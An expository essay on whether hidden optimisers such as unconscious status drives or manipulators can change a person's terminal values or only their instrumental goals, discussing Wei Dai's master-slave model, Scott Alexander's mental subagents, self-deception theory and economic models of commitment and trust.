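# Whether hidden optimisers can change a person's terminal values or only their instrumental goals

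## What the question asks and the terms it needs

People's goals change over a lifetime, often for reasons they cannot give. *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009), a post by Wei Dai on the forum LessWrong, describes a number theorist who has a sudden revelation that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and goes into politics and philanthropy instead. The number theorist does not know what caused the change. In Wei Dai's account, an unconscious part of the mind that pursues status and power changed the number theorist's interests to gain more status and power.

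That unconscious part is an example of a hidden optimiser, a process inside or outside the person that steers their goals towards an aim they do not know of. An advertiser or a cult recruiter can play the same role from outside. Philosophers, economists and psychologists disagree about how deeply such steering can change a person's goals. Any of three explanations would account for the number theorist's change of career. They may now care about politics for its own sake, as they once cared about prime numbers. They may have wanted admiration all along, and have only come to believe that politics is the better way to get it. Or they may have picked up the language of public service without caring about it any more than they did before.

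### Ends and means

A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something they want because they believe it leads to something else they want. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) illustrates the difference with a sister who has pneumonia. "I want to give my sister penicillin" and "I want to save my sister's life" use the same verb, but only the first depends on what the person expects penicillin to do. Someone who came to believe that penicillin would kill their sister would fight just as hard to keep it from her.

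Yudkowsky then writes the decision out as arithmetic. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that a higher number means the person prefers that outcome: here 1 if the sister lives and 0 if she dies. Beliefs come in separately, as the probability of each outcome given each action. She lives with probability 0.9 if she gets the penicillin and 0.3 if she does not. The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of utility times probability:

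EU(a) = Σ U(o) × P(o | a)

This gives 0.9 for treating her and 0.3 for leaving her untreated. The formula assigns no value to penicillin itself. Terminal values are in U, while the drug's appeal comes entirely from P, so anyone who controls the probabilities a person assigns can reverse their instrumental goals without changing their utility function. A hidden optimiser might therefore redirect most of what a person does without altering anything they want for its own sake.

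Other values can outweigh a terminal value. Yudkowsky's speaker would weep and withhold the penicillin if saving the sister would also cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, but would still value her life for its own sake. People also don't reliably know their terminal values. Yudkowsky thinks they can discover them only through "error-prone projects of cognitive archaeology". A stated goal, the goal a person sincerely reports having, may therefore differ from what guides their actions.

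Philosophers make much the same distinction in other terms. In *Preference Change* (2023), Strohmaier and Messerli call a preference derived if another of the person's preferences, together with their beliefs, grounds or justifies it, and fundamental if none does. Someone indifferent between two lottery tickets will prefer the left one on learning that it has won. Only a derived preference has changed, because they always wanted a winning ticket. Strohmaier and Messerli also describe an outgoing person who loses their taste for company after learning from a letter that a loved one has died. The letter causes the change, but the person has not concluded from it that parties are a poor means to some further end. A new belief can therefore change more than a person's preferences about means, which matters for anyone who argues that manipulators only change beliefs.

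The phrase "for its own sake" can also mislead. *Two distinctions in goodness* (Korsgaard 1996, first published in 1983) separates the contrast between ends and means from the contrast between things that are good in themselves and things that get their goodness from elsewhere. *Objective and Unconditioned Value* (Langton 2007) reads the first contrast as being about how we value things and the second as being about how things have value, and gives cases where the two don't match. A miser values money for its own sake although money is only useful, and a child values a tattered teddy bear for its own sake although the bear may have no value at all. In this report, "terminal value" refers only to how a person values something. If status-seeking has left the former number theorist devoted to a worthless political cause, the worthlessness of the cause is no evidence that the devotion is instrumental.

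Langton also finds that the contrast between ends and means leaves out some of the ways people value things. A man may value his wedding ring because of its association with his marriage, neither as an end in itself nor as a means to anything else. Wants of this kind are hard to describe in terms of outcomes and probabilities, and a person's attachment to a cause or a profession may sometimes be more like valuing the ring than like valuing penicillin for what it cures.

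Two more terms concern what people think of their own wants. A reflective preference is one that a person still endorses after examining it. It may be a preference about which desires to have. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff's entry on preferences (2022) in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* gives the example of an addict who would prefer not to prefer smoking, a type of case that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made central to his theory of the person. Idealised values are the values a person would have after some specified improvement. In the philosopher Richard Arneson's version, which Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff quote, the person deliberates thoroughly and calmly, with all the relevant information and no errors of reasoning. They add that there seems to be no easy way to work out these values from a person's actual preferences and circumstances.

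### What a hidden optimiser could change

There are at least five places where a hidden optimiser might act:

- What the person says. The number theorist talks about justice at dinner and wants what they wanted before. Some of this talk may be signalling, behaviour whose function is to convince others that one has some quality.
- Their beliefs, for instance about how much good a politician can do.
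- Their instrumental goals, which normally shift when the beliefs behind them do.
- Their terminal values.
- The standards by which they reflect, such as what they accept as a good reason or which desires they approve of having.

An optimiser that changed the standards people use to check their beliefs and wants would be especially hard to detect. Someone whose standards had shifted to suit their new values could examine those values carefully and would still approve of them.

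Manipulation is influence that bypasses or misuses a person's judgement instead of giving them reasons. Writers on manipulation have a shorter list. Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* compares the manipulator to someone adjusting levers in a machine, and names three levers: belief, desire and emotion. Desire here covers both means and ends, so manipulators' influence on desires does not by itself show that they change terminal values. Emotion is relevant through its effects on beliefs and desires.

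In a simple example, the only thing a donor wants for its own sake is for children to get help. The donor can pay for either a charity gala, which would help 2 children, or a clinic, which would help 5, and chooses the clinic.

Suppose someone falsely persuades the donor that the gala would help 10 children. The donor picks the gala over the clinic, 10 to 5, with the same utility function as before. Now suppose instead that nobody deceives the donor, but they have come to value status for its own sake, and one point of status counts as much as one child helped. The gala brings 8 points of status and the clinic 1. The donor now scores the gala at 2 + 8 = 10 and the clinic at 5 + 1 = 6, and again picks the gala.

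An onlooker who saw only the cheque could not tell the two donors apart. They come apart when something else changes:

| | Original donor | Deceived donor | Altered donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gala against clinic, as the donor sees it | 2 against 5 | 10 against 5 | 10 against 6 |
| Choice | Clinic | Gala | Gala |
| Choice once the donor has the true figures | Clinic | Clinic (5 against 2) | Gala (10 against 6) |
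| Choice if both gifts are anonymous and bring no status | Clinic | Gala (10 against 5) | Clinic (5 against 2) |

Learning the true figures brings the deceived donor back to the clinic but has no effect on the altered donor, who already knew them. Anonymity brings the altered donor back but has no effect on the deceived one. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff draw the same distinction between models of preference change. In some models, a preference changes because a belief does, as when a person stops buying fluoride toothpaste because they no longer think it prevents cavities. In others, the evaluation itself changes, as when someone tires of their favourite mustard.

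The arithmetic is tidy because the example stipulates what each donor wants. With real people that is exactly what nobody can see.

### Testing whether a want is terminal

The donors' case still suggests a test. If a person believes that something they want serves a further end, we can remove that belief and see whether they still want the thing. If they don't, that is good evidence that the want was instrumental to that end. If they do, that end cannot have been their only reason for wanting it.

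In-Mind's *Altruism*, an article by social psychologists who study helping behaviour, recommends finding out whether a student is interested in a subject or only in the grade by looking at what happens to the interest after the grades are in. Asking the student is not enough, because people often do not know their ultimate goals or will not reveal them. Yudkowsky's version is a thought experiment in which you ask yourself whether you would still do X if Y were true, though he warns that such dilemmas can mislead.

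A desire's survival rules out only one end at a time, and another hidden end may remain. The altered donor still wants the gala after seeing the true figures, but wants it for the status rather than for its own sake. The debate over psychological egoism, the thesis that everyone ultimately pursues only their own benefit, has many examples of such hidden ends. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* retells a story in which Abraham Lincoln, while defending that thesis, stops to rescue some drowning piglets. Told that he has refuted himself, he replies that he did it for his own peace of mind. Batson and Shaw (1991) point out that even a soldier who throws himself on a grenade may have acted to escape the guilt he expected to feel if he didn't. An experimenter can remove praise, reward and the chance of guilt one at a time, but can't be sure that the list of possible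 ends is complete.

Hidden optimisers can also make the test fail in the other direction. Suppose politics stops bringing the former number theorist any status, and their interest in it fades. In Wei Dai's model, the unconscious part replaces a person's interests when circumstances change, so the interest could have been terminal while it lasted, even though its fading suggests that they were after status all along. One reader of the post wrote that they had given up computer games because the unconscious part took away the pleasure when it "realized" that the games brought no real-world status. Another reader strongly suspected that the decision had been the person's own. The loss of interest fits both accounts. It helps to change only what the person believes and check the want immediately, before any optimiser has responded, but few real situations allow that.

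The test also shows only whether a value is terminal at the time of testing. A student may start on a subject for the grades and end up liking it, and a test at the end of the course would reveal a terminal value but not when it arose. Strohmaier and Messerli mention a citizen who prefers democracy partly because it curbs corruption and partly for its own sake, and whose preference would outlast the loss of its justification. If a demagogue had earlier praised democracy to this citizen, the preference's survival would not show that the demagogue had created the terminal part. To show that an influence changed a terminal value, we would need evidence that the same want failed the test before the influence and passed it afterwards, which most anecdotes about changed people don't provide.

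### Causing a value and owning it

Someone who hears the number theorist's story may object that the new passion for politics is not really the number theorist's own. This could mean that no terminal value has changed and the number theorist is still pursuing admiration by a new route. It could also mean that a terminal value has changed and the new one is foreign to them. Whether an influence can change terminal values is a psychological question, at least once the terms are fixed, and the link-removal test is relevant to it. Whether the changed values count as the person's own depends on what makes any value someone's own, which evidence about causes cannot settle alone.

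The two questions are easy to confuse because thought experiments often assume an answer to the causal one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, "manipulation" in the literature on free will typically means the radical reprogramming of all or most of an agent's beliefs and desires, which is very different from ordinary flattery and pressure. A philosopher who asks whether the victim of such reprogramming is responsible for what they do next has assumed that someone can rewrite terminal values. We may learn a great deal about ownership from the answer, but it is not evidence that an advertiser or an unconscious drive for status can rewrite terminal values.

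People can agree on what caused a preference to change and still disagree about whether the new preference is the person's own. Strohmaier and Messerli expect both heroin and children's ordinary physical maturation to alter fundamental preferences, because both affect the nervous system that underlies those preferences. Most people would hesitate to call a craving for heroin the addict's own value, but they wouldn't doubt that a woman's tastes are her own just because she lacked them at six.

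Wei Dai's post is mainly about ownership. Wei Dai starts from a model in which the unconscious part can change what the conscious part wants for its own sake, then asks whose preferences should count as the agent's. Taking the agent as a whole suggests that health, sex, status and power are the true terminal values and that the love of mathematics was "merely instrumental", a subgoal given to a subordinate process. Taking the conscious part alone makes the love of mathematics as terminal as anything can be, until it disappears. A compromise is also possible, though Wei Dai does not quite see the rationale for it. "Instrumental" is used here in a different sense from the one defined above, which depends on the person's own beliefs and wants. The love of mathematics served the aims of the unconscious part, but it was a terminal value by that definition, because the number theorist did not believe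 it would bring them status.

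## The view that an unconscious part of the mind rewrites terminal values

The number theorist comes from a model in which a hidden optimiser changes what someone wants for its own sake. In *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, Wei Dai describes a simple imaginary agent with some human-like features, as a test case for anyone hoping to work out people's true preferences by a formal method. The model deliberately omits a good deal, including akrasia, which is failing to do what you think best. Wei Dai says the writings of the economist Robin Hanson largely inspired it.

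### How the master controls the slave

In Wei Dai's model, the agent has two subagents, each with its own goals. The master stands for the unconscious parts of a human mind and the slave for the conscious parts. The master has four terminal values: health, sex, status and power. Dai supposes that a fairly simple utility function could represent them. These values stay the same throughout life, although the master's strategies change with circumstances.

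The slave chooses every action, so the master can influence what the agent does only through what the slave wants. The master can use pleasure and pain, as when the slave finds something tasty and enjoys eating it. It can also perform what Wei Dai calls surgery on the slave's terminal values. For example, the master might make the slave obsessed with number theory as a way to gain status as a mathematician. The slave therefore wants pleasure, the absence of pain, and whatever else the master has added. It normally knows nothing about the master. Pleasures and pains just seem to follow certain events, and its other interests come and go for no reason it can see.

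The following example uses invented numbers to show how the surgery works. Suppose the slave can devote itself to mathematics, politics, or a machine that stimulates its brain's pleasure centres.

| | Mathematics | Politics | Pleasure machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the master at age 25 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Pleasure for the slave | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Slave's total after surgery at 25 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 3 | 10 − 20 = −10 |
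| Value to the master at age 50 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Slave's total after surgery at 50 | 3 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 10 − 20 = −10 |

A slave that cared only about pleasure would choose the machine, which is worthless to the master. The master therefore gives it a love of mathematics, worth 5 points, and a horror of the machine, worth minus 20. By age 50, mathematics no longer brings status, so the master moves the 5 points to politics. The slave's scores do not include status, so if someone convinced the 25-year-old that mathematics would never bring any admiration, the total for mathematics would still be 8, at least until the master responded.

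### What the model explains

Wei Dai offers the model partly because it explains four familiar facts about people. The first is that people who succeed in a prestigious field often say, apparently sincerely, that they never cared about prestige. In the model, the slave controls speech and doesn't know the master's aims, so it is telling the truth about itself when it says that it loves mathematics for its own sake.

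People also want pleasure, yet most recoil from wire-heading, a life of direct electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres. In the model, the master gives the slave a terminal value against wire-heading because a wire-head has little chance of sex, status or power, and the slave can't quite say why it objects. But anyone who wants friends or achievements for their own sake already has a reason to refuse the electrode, wherever those wants came from, so the model adds only an account of why the refusal is hard to justify.

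Corruption by power is a better case. Someone seeks office in order to help people, gets it, and gives up on helping once their position is secure. In Wei Dai's explanation, the altruism was real beforehand, and the candidate could honestly claim to have no other motive. But a reformer who stops reforming may also have been lying from the start, or may have learned in office that the reforms would not work. To favour Wei Dai's explanation over these, we would need evidence from before the person gained power, such as sacrifices they made to help others when there was nobody to impress.

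The last fact is the variety of human interests, from abstract art and astronomy to sports and model trains. Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* asks why evolution gave humans any motive except spreading their genes. Part of the answer is that no brain could represent the concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago, so evolution could not give humans a single drive to serve it. Wei Dai replies that this explains why human values are complicated, but not why interests differ so much between people or change for no apparent reason. A master that looked for the best opportunity for each person would explain both. Wei Dai had in mind the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who turned from mathematics to politics. Wei Dai later reported feeling more sympathy for people who make that change.

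One reader of the post thought a status-seeking master was unlikely to choose mathematics. Another pointed out that Isaac Newton gained a great deal of status from it. The first reader replied that far too few people gain status from mathematics to justify the number and talent of those who have gone into it, and suspected a cruder mechanism. Societies need people to pay sustained attention to unnatural tasks, such as digging or hunting whales, so humans may have evolved a general tendency to become obsessed with whatever the people around them encourage. An obsession with mathematics would then be an occasional misfire of this tendency.

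The numbers are evidence against a master that calculates well. A defender could point out that small groups have their own rankings, and that a model-train builder may have high status in their club. But if every hobby offers status, status-seeking doesn't explain why someone took up model trains rather than astronomy.

The cruder mechanism would still give people new terminal values by a process they don't know about, but nothing in it would select those values to suit an aim. An outsider could supply the aim, however. A cult recruiter who knew how people respond to encouragement could praise them for devotion and wait for the devotion to become sincere.

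### Whether the master is just evolution

The same reader argued that the master in the story is evolution and the slave is the brain. If so, the story of the number theorist can't be right as told, because natural selection works over generations and can't respond when one mathematician's career stalls. Another reader described people as slaves whose masters are dead. In this view, the influences on us are leftovers that make surprisingly little sense outside the environment in which they evolved, and they don't make counterplans when we plan to resist them. A person who wanted to keep their interest in mathematics would then face a fixed obstacle, which is much easier to get round than an opponent.

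Wei Dai answered the charge that the master is only evolution under another name by saying that it stands for unconscious parts of a living mind. Hanson had read it the same way, as something able to watch the conscious mind and react to it. Wei Dai also asked what else could be changing people's interests without their awareness and in an apparently purposeful way. This question assumes that the changes are purposeful, but a simple inherited rule, such as losing interest in whatever has stopped earning praise, would look purposeful too. Such a rule would count as a hidden optimiser, but it would be far cruder than the master and could not evaluate a career in politics before the person had tried one.

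The objection about pain is harder to answer. If the master could decide when to inflict pain, it would surely switch it off whenever that served its aims, and torture wouldn't hurt. Since torture does hurt, the link between injury and pain must be more or less fixed, and the first of the master's two powers is much weaker than Wei Dai supposes. The model could still rely on the master's power to rewrite terminal values, but there is less everyday evidence for that power, because everyone has felt pain after an injury while nobody has observed an unconscious process installing a terminal value.

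### Why the aim would stay hidden

A master with these aims could in principle tell the slave about them. The usual explanation for the secrecy comes from an evolutionary theory of self-deception. The psychologist William von Hippel and the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers argue in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011) that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. A person who knows they are lying gives signs of it. *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception*, an earlier work by Trivers, lists eye movements, voice quality and sweaty palms. Someone who believes the falsehood isn't under the stress of lying, so they show none of these signs.

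Von Hippel and Trivers add that self-deceivers avoid the mental effort of keeping up a lie and may suffer less retribution if the truth comes out. Thinking too well of oneself also lets a person display more confidence than the facts warrant, which has social benefits. Such self-flattery seems common. Trivers reports that 94% of professors placed themselves in the top half of their profession.

People can be wrong about their own motives. Trivers gives an example from his own life. He wants to go to a place, C, but can't justify the time and expense. When he gets a chance to visit B, which is close to C, he eagerly accepts. He thinks of C only when he arrives at B, and by then the trip is short and easy to justify. If anyone had challenged him earlier, he could have truthfully said that C had not crossed his mind.

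This theory concerns false beliefs, and acquiring a false belief about one's motives doesn't change them. Trivers wanted to get to C all along. If the number theorist's case is like his, the talk of public service is sincere but mistaken, and the underlying desire is still for admiration. Wei Dai's model requires an actual change in values, because the slave really loves mathematics and then stops. Perhaps actually having a value convinces other people better than mistakenly believing one has it. There is a formal argument for this, but it isn't part of the theory of self-deception.

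### Sincere values with limited power

In Wei Dai's model, the values that the master installs strongly influence behaviour because the slave chooses the actions. Wei Dai imagines the slave turning on the master by building an altruistic artificial intelligence and switching it on before the master can delete the altruism. Most people who profess altruism pose far less danger to their own interests. The blogger Scott Alexander set out to explain why in *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents* (Alexander 2010), which revises the model so that the unconscious part also controls action.

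Alexander compares the conscious part of the mind to a public relations agency. The unconscious part has drives for sex, status and survival, which do little to win friends in polite society. Most people lie too badly to get away with pretending to value compassion and honour. The solution is a conscious part that has access to speech and sincerely holds these values, so there is no lie for others to detect.

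Some physiological evidence supports the idea that the unconscious part controls action. Trivers cites measurements in which brain activity begins about 350 milliseconds before a person consciously intends to act, and the act follows 200 milliseconds after the intention. He concludes that the conscious mind seems to be more of an onlooker than a decision-maker. That may be true of small movements, but a lead of a third of a second is weak evidence about which part of the mind makes a decision like choosing a career.

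If the unconscious part ignored the conscious part's values, the result would be a perfect hypocrite, someone whose words had no connection with their actions. Alexander thinks this would fail in two ways. Other people would notice and stop making agreements with someone who never kept any. The conscious part would also notice, and after the person had sworn eternal love and left the next day many times, it could no longer make the vow without some doubt. So the unconscious part has to let the admirable values guide some of what the person does.

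How much it allows depends on costs and benefits. In Alexander's example, a man is in love with a woman who would be impressed by someone who cares about rainforests, and he is deciding whether to give money to the World Wildlife Fund, a conservation charity. The answer depends on how much he wants to win her, how far the gift would help to convince her, and how much it costs. As a rough rule, he gives if

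value of winning her × increase in his chances > cost of the gift

Suppose winning her is worth $2,000 to him and the gift would raise his chances by 5 percentage points. He will then donate up to $100, or nothing if the charity's minimum is $1,000. The conscious part of his mind is also an audience, and it would become suspicious if he gave only when a date was watching. So he also has to give occasionally to a stranger who makes a good case for a small donation. Alexander calls this self-signalling.

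Alexander describes crossing the street to avoid a beggar, which seems odd whether or not he wanted beggars to have his money. In the model, a direct request would have forced the unconscious part to give up either some money or some of the conscious part's belief in its own compassion, and crossing the street let him keep both.

Several readers offered more mundane explanations for avoiding beggars. One said that beggars can smell unpleasant. Another said that people avoid awkward encounters of all kinds, including calls from telemarketers. The second explanation is close to Alexander's own, since refusing a beggar is awkward partly because it feels unkind. But it fits a person with a single, undivided mind just as well.

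Crossing the street only works if the conscious part doesn't think about what has happened. Once Alexander had thought about it, he saw how silly it was and considered himself unlikely to do it again. In his view, the unconscious part therefore gains by keeping the conscious part's reasoning weak. Someone who works out that their concern for the rainforest means cycling to work must either cycle or become a less convincing environmentalist, and they avoid both if they never work it out. The unconscious part can't weaken this reasoning too much, because it still needs the conscious part's language and powers of argument. As a result, the conscious part mostly finds reasons for decisions it didn't make. A buyer who just likes the green car better will come up with a case for buying it. Alexander also mentions people whose limbs move because of magnetic stimulation of the brain, and who then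 invent a plausible reason for the movement.

On this account, the admirable values are terminal for the conscious part but have only a limited influence on behaviour. A person may sincerely believe that saving a child's life, which Alexander estimates costs $900, matters more than a plasma television, and still go on buying televisions. Attention can increase the values' influence, as it did with the beggar. One reader complained that trying to be rational is pointless if the unconscious part runs everything, but in Alexander's model reasoning has some effect because noticing an inconsistency makes it harder for the unconscious part to continue.

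The conscious part may not value compassion at all, but only thinking of itself as compassionate. Avoiding a beggar spares the passer-by some guilt without helping the beggar, and Batson and Shaw's soldier may have had a similar motive. Alexander could answer that the unconscious part crossed the street, so the crossing is no evidence about what the conscious part wants. But almost any action can be attributed to the unconscious part, so this answer makes the conscious value very hard to detect. The best evidence for that value is what people do after they notice their own avoidance. Alexander decided to stop crossing the street when he could have looked for a better excuse, though someone who cared only about feeling compassionate might have decided the same.

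### Whether the unconscious part is an agent

Both models treat the unconscious part as a planner with steady aims. A reader of Wei Dai's post objected that neither half of the model is an agent in its own right. The reader described the conscious part as largely an observer, an abstract reasoner and a spokesperson, more like a computer's graphics chip than an enslaved person, and unable to control a person's behaviour alone.

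Readers of Alexander's post made similar points. JanetK accepted that much mental activity is unconscious but thought it belonged to a single mind that is aware of only some of what it does. Another reader, torekp, was willing to sort mental processes into conscious and unconscious ones but objected to crediting the unconscious ones with a high degree of coherence and sophisticated goals. Michael Vassar proposed that there are many unconscious systems, some of them agents in the way that animals are and others not agents at all.

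Alexander replied to JanetK with a list of posts about decisions people make for reasons they can't report, and said his model was an attempt to explain why this happens. But JanetK had not denied that it happens, and the fact that a process is unconscious is no evidence about whether it has aims of its own.

The theory of self-deception doesn't require a second agent either. Von Hippel and Trivers argue that one self can be both deceiver and deceived because conscious memories and attitudes can be separate from unconscious ones, and automatic processes can be separate from controlled ones. Trivers goes further and denies that the mind divides into a conscious part and an unconscious part. He says consciousness comes in many degrees, as when we feel anxious without knowing why.

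Trivers also gives an example from his own life of an unconscious process with a selfish function. He discovered that he was a petty thief because his pockets kept filling with other people's pens, matches and lighters. He once took a full set of keys from a school principal's desk while the two of them were talking. After at least 40 years, he was still unaware of each theft before, during and immediately after it. He attributes the habit to an unconscious "module" that natural selection favoured, but it works badly. He pockets his own chalk in the middle of lectures, which leaves him nothing to write with, and the chalk is no use at home because he has no blackboard there. This fits a habit triggered by any small object within reach better than it fits a planner seeking useful objects, which would have stopped.

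A collection of such habits could bias what a person notices, remembers and enjoys, and over the years their interests might drift towards whatever wins approval. It would have much more trouble producing the number theorist's sudden revelation, which requires something to register that mathematics no longer brings rewards, compare it with the alternatives, and change the right value at the right time. One reader defended two-part models as useful so long as nobody takes them too literally. That is reasonable for most purposes, but to show that a hidden optimiser can rewrite terminal values, the model's claim that it does so must be literally true. The objection therefore still applies to Wei Dai's master, and to Alexander's unconscious part whenever it plans ahead.

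### Whether the model only fits what we already knew

A reader called Psychohistorian compared Alexander's model to epicycles, the extra circles that early astronomers added to make their theory of the planets fit observations. Another reader, BenP, wanted a plausible account of how the two parts evolved. BenP said that without one, anyone can give the parts whatever motives fit the data.

Alexander answered BenP by describing the evolutionary pressures. People who couldn't signal good qualities would be unsuccessful, and people who signalled them but never acted accordingly would be unconvincing. This explains why partial hypocrisy would be an advantage once people were judging one another's motives, but not why evolution would produce a whole conscious mind for the purpose. Psychohistorian pointed out that evolving better ways of hiding lies would be much easier. That is a strong objection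 to the claim that consciousness exists for signalling, but it has little force against von Hippel and Trivers, who need only say that evolution biased a conscious mind that people already had.

Tim Tyler made a related suggestion, that consciousness contains whatever a person needs to reflect on in order to function. Alexander thought this led to a different prediction: if the conscious mind exists to reflect, the reasons people give for their decisions should always be correct, whereas his own model predicts that they are mostly justifications after the fact. Tyler rejected the contrast. He agreed that the brain has a public relations department, but pictured consciousness as the business park where that department has its headquarters, alongside a lot of other things. Both therefore expect people to give inaccurate reasons, so finding more of them would not support Alexander's model over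 Tyler's view.

A reader called cousin_it found a riskier prediction. If people pursue their professed goals only as far as signalling requires, they should suffer less akrasia when they must reach the goal to impress anyone than when visible effort is enough. Cousin_it wasn't sure that this held in their own life. Alexander mentioned Vassar's complaint that many people volunteered to help an organisation but few finished the projects it gave them. But he said that this complaint was one of the inspirations for the model, so it can hardly also serve as a test of it. Another reader said that they worked harder on a project after telling people about it, but they knew they were trying to avoid looking bad, so the motive wasn't hidden.

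The model fits some ordinary facts poorly. People sometimes pursue selfish goals openly and say so in public, which would be strange if the conscious mind worked like a public relations agency. One critic thought that anybody reasonably good at introspection would find a mixture of conflicting goals, not only admirable ones. Alexander replied that he does find in himself a wish to help other people. The critic asked whether he didn't also find a wish for sex and status, and pointed out that he must be aware of both because he wrote the post.

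Alexander himself listed two gaps in the model. First, it doesn't explain how a conscious inference reaches the unconscious part, as when an airline passenger works out that a shouting man with a countdown timer is a threat and feels afraid. A commenter named pjeby gave a decent answer, that the unconscious part responds to imagined events as well as real ones. The more serious gap is that Alexander had no theory of when the conscious part will make excuses for the unconscious part and when it will criticise it, as people with a fear of flying often do when they say that flying is safe and their own brain is being stupid. Because the model allows for both without predicting which will happen, it is hard to prove wrong.

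His general defence was that he knew of no other model that tried to explain mental conflict as a whole, and that his was no crazier than the data required. This justifies working on the model further but gives little reason to believe it.

A better test would look directly at changes in values. If Wei Dai is right, people should lose interest in things that stop bringing them status, even if they haven't noticed the loss of status and wouldn't have minded it. The same would be true if people become obsessed with whatever earns encouragement. But a master that plans ahead should sometimes give people a passion for a new field before anyone has praised them for it, which a mechanism that only responds to praise could not do.

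## Why real values can pay better than faked ones

An unconscious part of the mind that cared only about status could make the conscious part want status too, and let it claim other interests when that helped. This looks simpler than installing a real love of mathematics, so Wei Dai's and Alexander's models need to explain why a real love would work better. Economists have worked out two reasons why it might. Other people may rely on someone who really has the value, and the value may guide someone who doesn't know enough to pursue the aim behind it directly.

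The first reason comes from the economist Robert Frank (1987), who asks in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* what tastes the purely self-interested agent of economic theory would pick for itself. His example is blushing. A blush that exposes a lie is embarrassing at the time, but a reputation as a blusher is a great advantage where people need to be trusted. The same applies whenever people gain by binding themselves to do something they will later be tempted not to do.

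### A conscience in the trust game

A small game with invented payoffs shows how this works. A truster decides whether to deal with a trustee, who then either honours the trust or betrays it. The payoffs are material, such as money or status. The last column shows how a trustee who dislikes betraying people would value each outcome, if betrayal felt as bad as losing 2 points.

| | Truster gets | Trustee gets | Value to a trustee with the dislike |
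|---|---|---|---|
| No trust | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trust honoured | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Trust betrayed | −1 | 3 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

A selfish trustee prefers 3 to 2 and would betray. The truster can work this out and refuses to deal, so the selfish trustee gets 0. The other trustee, who doesn't care only about material success, prefers 2 to 1 and would honour the trust. If the truster can see this, they deal, and this trustee gets 2, which is more than the selfish one gets.

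Promising to behave would not help the selfish trustee, who would have no reason to keep the promise once the truster had dealt. Valuing honesty only as a means to being trusted would not help either, because the truster has already trusted them by the time the trustee chooses. The dislike has to hold when honesty brings no further benefit. It also has to be strong enough, because a dislike worth less than 1 would leave betrayal more attractive.

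Other commitments have the same structure. *Promises and Endogenous Reneging Costs* models two partners who each gain by working slightly less than the other. If breaking a promise has no downside, both end up making no effort. If they feel worse the further they fall short of what they promised, they can still end up making some effort. A love of mathematics might play a similar role in a career. A university that gives a mathematician a permanent post can't easily make them work afterwards, so it has reason to prefer someone who would do mathematics anyway.

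### When people can fake a conscience

So far the truster has been able to see the trustee's dislike of betrayal. If honest and dishonest trustees look alike, the truster has to go by the share of trustees who are honest, *h*. Trusting brings 2 with probability *h* and −1 otherwise, so it pays when

2h − (1 − h) ≥ 0, or h ≥ 1/3

Above that share, trusters deal with everyone, so honest trustees earn 2 while betrayers earn 3. If more successful people leave more successors, the honest share falls until trusters do better by refusing to deal, and after that both kinds of trustee earn nothing. An optimiser that sought material success would do better to give a person only the appearance of a conscience.

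If trusters catch a faker with probability *d* and refuse to deal, fakers earn 3(1 − d) on average. Honest trustees still earn 2, so they do better than fakers if *d* is above 1/3. A conscience can therefore be an advantage even if most fakers go undetected. But trusters will take the risk only if enough trustees are already honest, so the first honest person in a population of fakers would gain nothing. If trusters catch half the fakers, for example, dealing with the trustees they don't catch is worthwhile only when at least a fifth of all trustees are honest.

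Trusters also have less reason to look for fakers when fakers are rare. Collins, in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, a summary of Frank's later book, explains that cheaters thrive when almost everyone is honest because nobody bothers to watch for them. If almost everyone cheats, the few honest people take great trouble to find one another and gain from trading together.

Suppose checking a trustee costs 0.1 and catches half the fakers. If h is the share of trustees who are honest, a check saves the truster a loss of 1 with probability (1 − h)/2, so it is worth making only while more than 20% of trustees are fakers. Fakers earn more than honest people when trusters don't check and less when they do, so the population settles at 80% honest people and 20% fakers, where both earn the same. This explains why real consciences persist, but it gives an optimiser choosing for one individual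 no reason to prefer a real conscience to a fake one.

Adriani and Sonderegger (2013) describe a different way for both trustworthy and untrustworthy people to persist. People tend to expect others to behave as they would themselves, so trustworthy people are more optimistic and less afraid to trade. In some cases, the gains from extra trade make up for what they lose by not cheating. This advantage comes from their optimism and doesn't depend on anyone recognising their honesty.

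### Letting preferences evolve

In 1992 the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced a general method for studying such cases, now called the indirect evolutionary approach. The researcher fixes the material payoffs and gives the players preferences that may differ from them. Players act on their preferences, but their material payoffs determine how many successors they have. The researcher then works out which preferences last. In the trust game, for example, the dislike of betrayal affected the trustee's choice, but the trustee's success depended only on the material payoff.

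*What to Maximize If You Must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2002) uses this method to show that many preferences besides honesty can be an advantage. In one example, two players each gain from their own activity but reduce the other's gains, as two producers of similar goods might. To illustrate with added numbers, suppose production is free and each producer's price is 300 minus their own output and minus half the other's output. Suppose also that one of them loves producing for its own sake and values each unit at 15 more than its price.

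| | First producer's output | Second producer's output | First producer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither loves producing | 120 | 120 | 14,400 |
| The first does, but the second doesn't know | 127.5 | 120 | 14,344 |
| The first does, and the second knows | 128 | 118 | 14,464 |

The first producer loves producing, so it makes too much and loses some profit. But a rival who knows about this love cuts back, and the first producer gains more from that than it lost.

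Heifetz and colleagues use "disposition" to mean the difference between what a player tries to achieve and their material payoff. The loss from a slight disposition is very small because the player's choice is still close to the best one. If the love of producing were a tenth as strong, the loss from overproducing would be about a hundredth as large, but the gain from the rival's response would still be about a tenth as large. The gain therefore outweighs the loss when the disposition is weak enough. Heifetz and colleagues prove that some amount of almost any disposition helps a player in almost every game of the kind they study, so a population won't settle into pursuing material payoffs alone. They state the result in similar terms in the 2007 published version.

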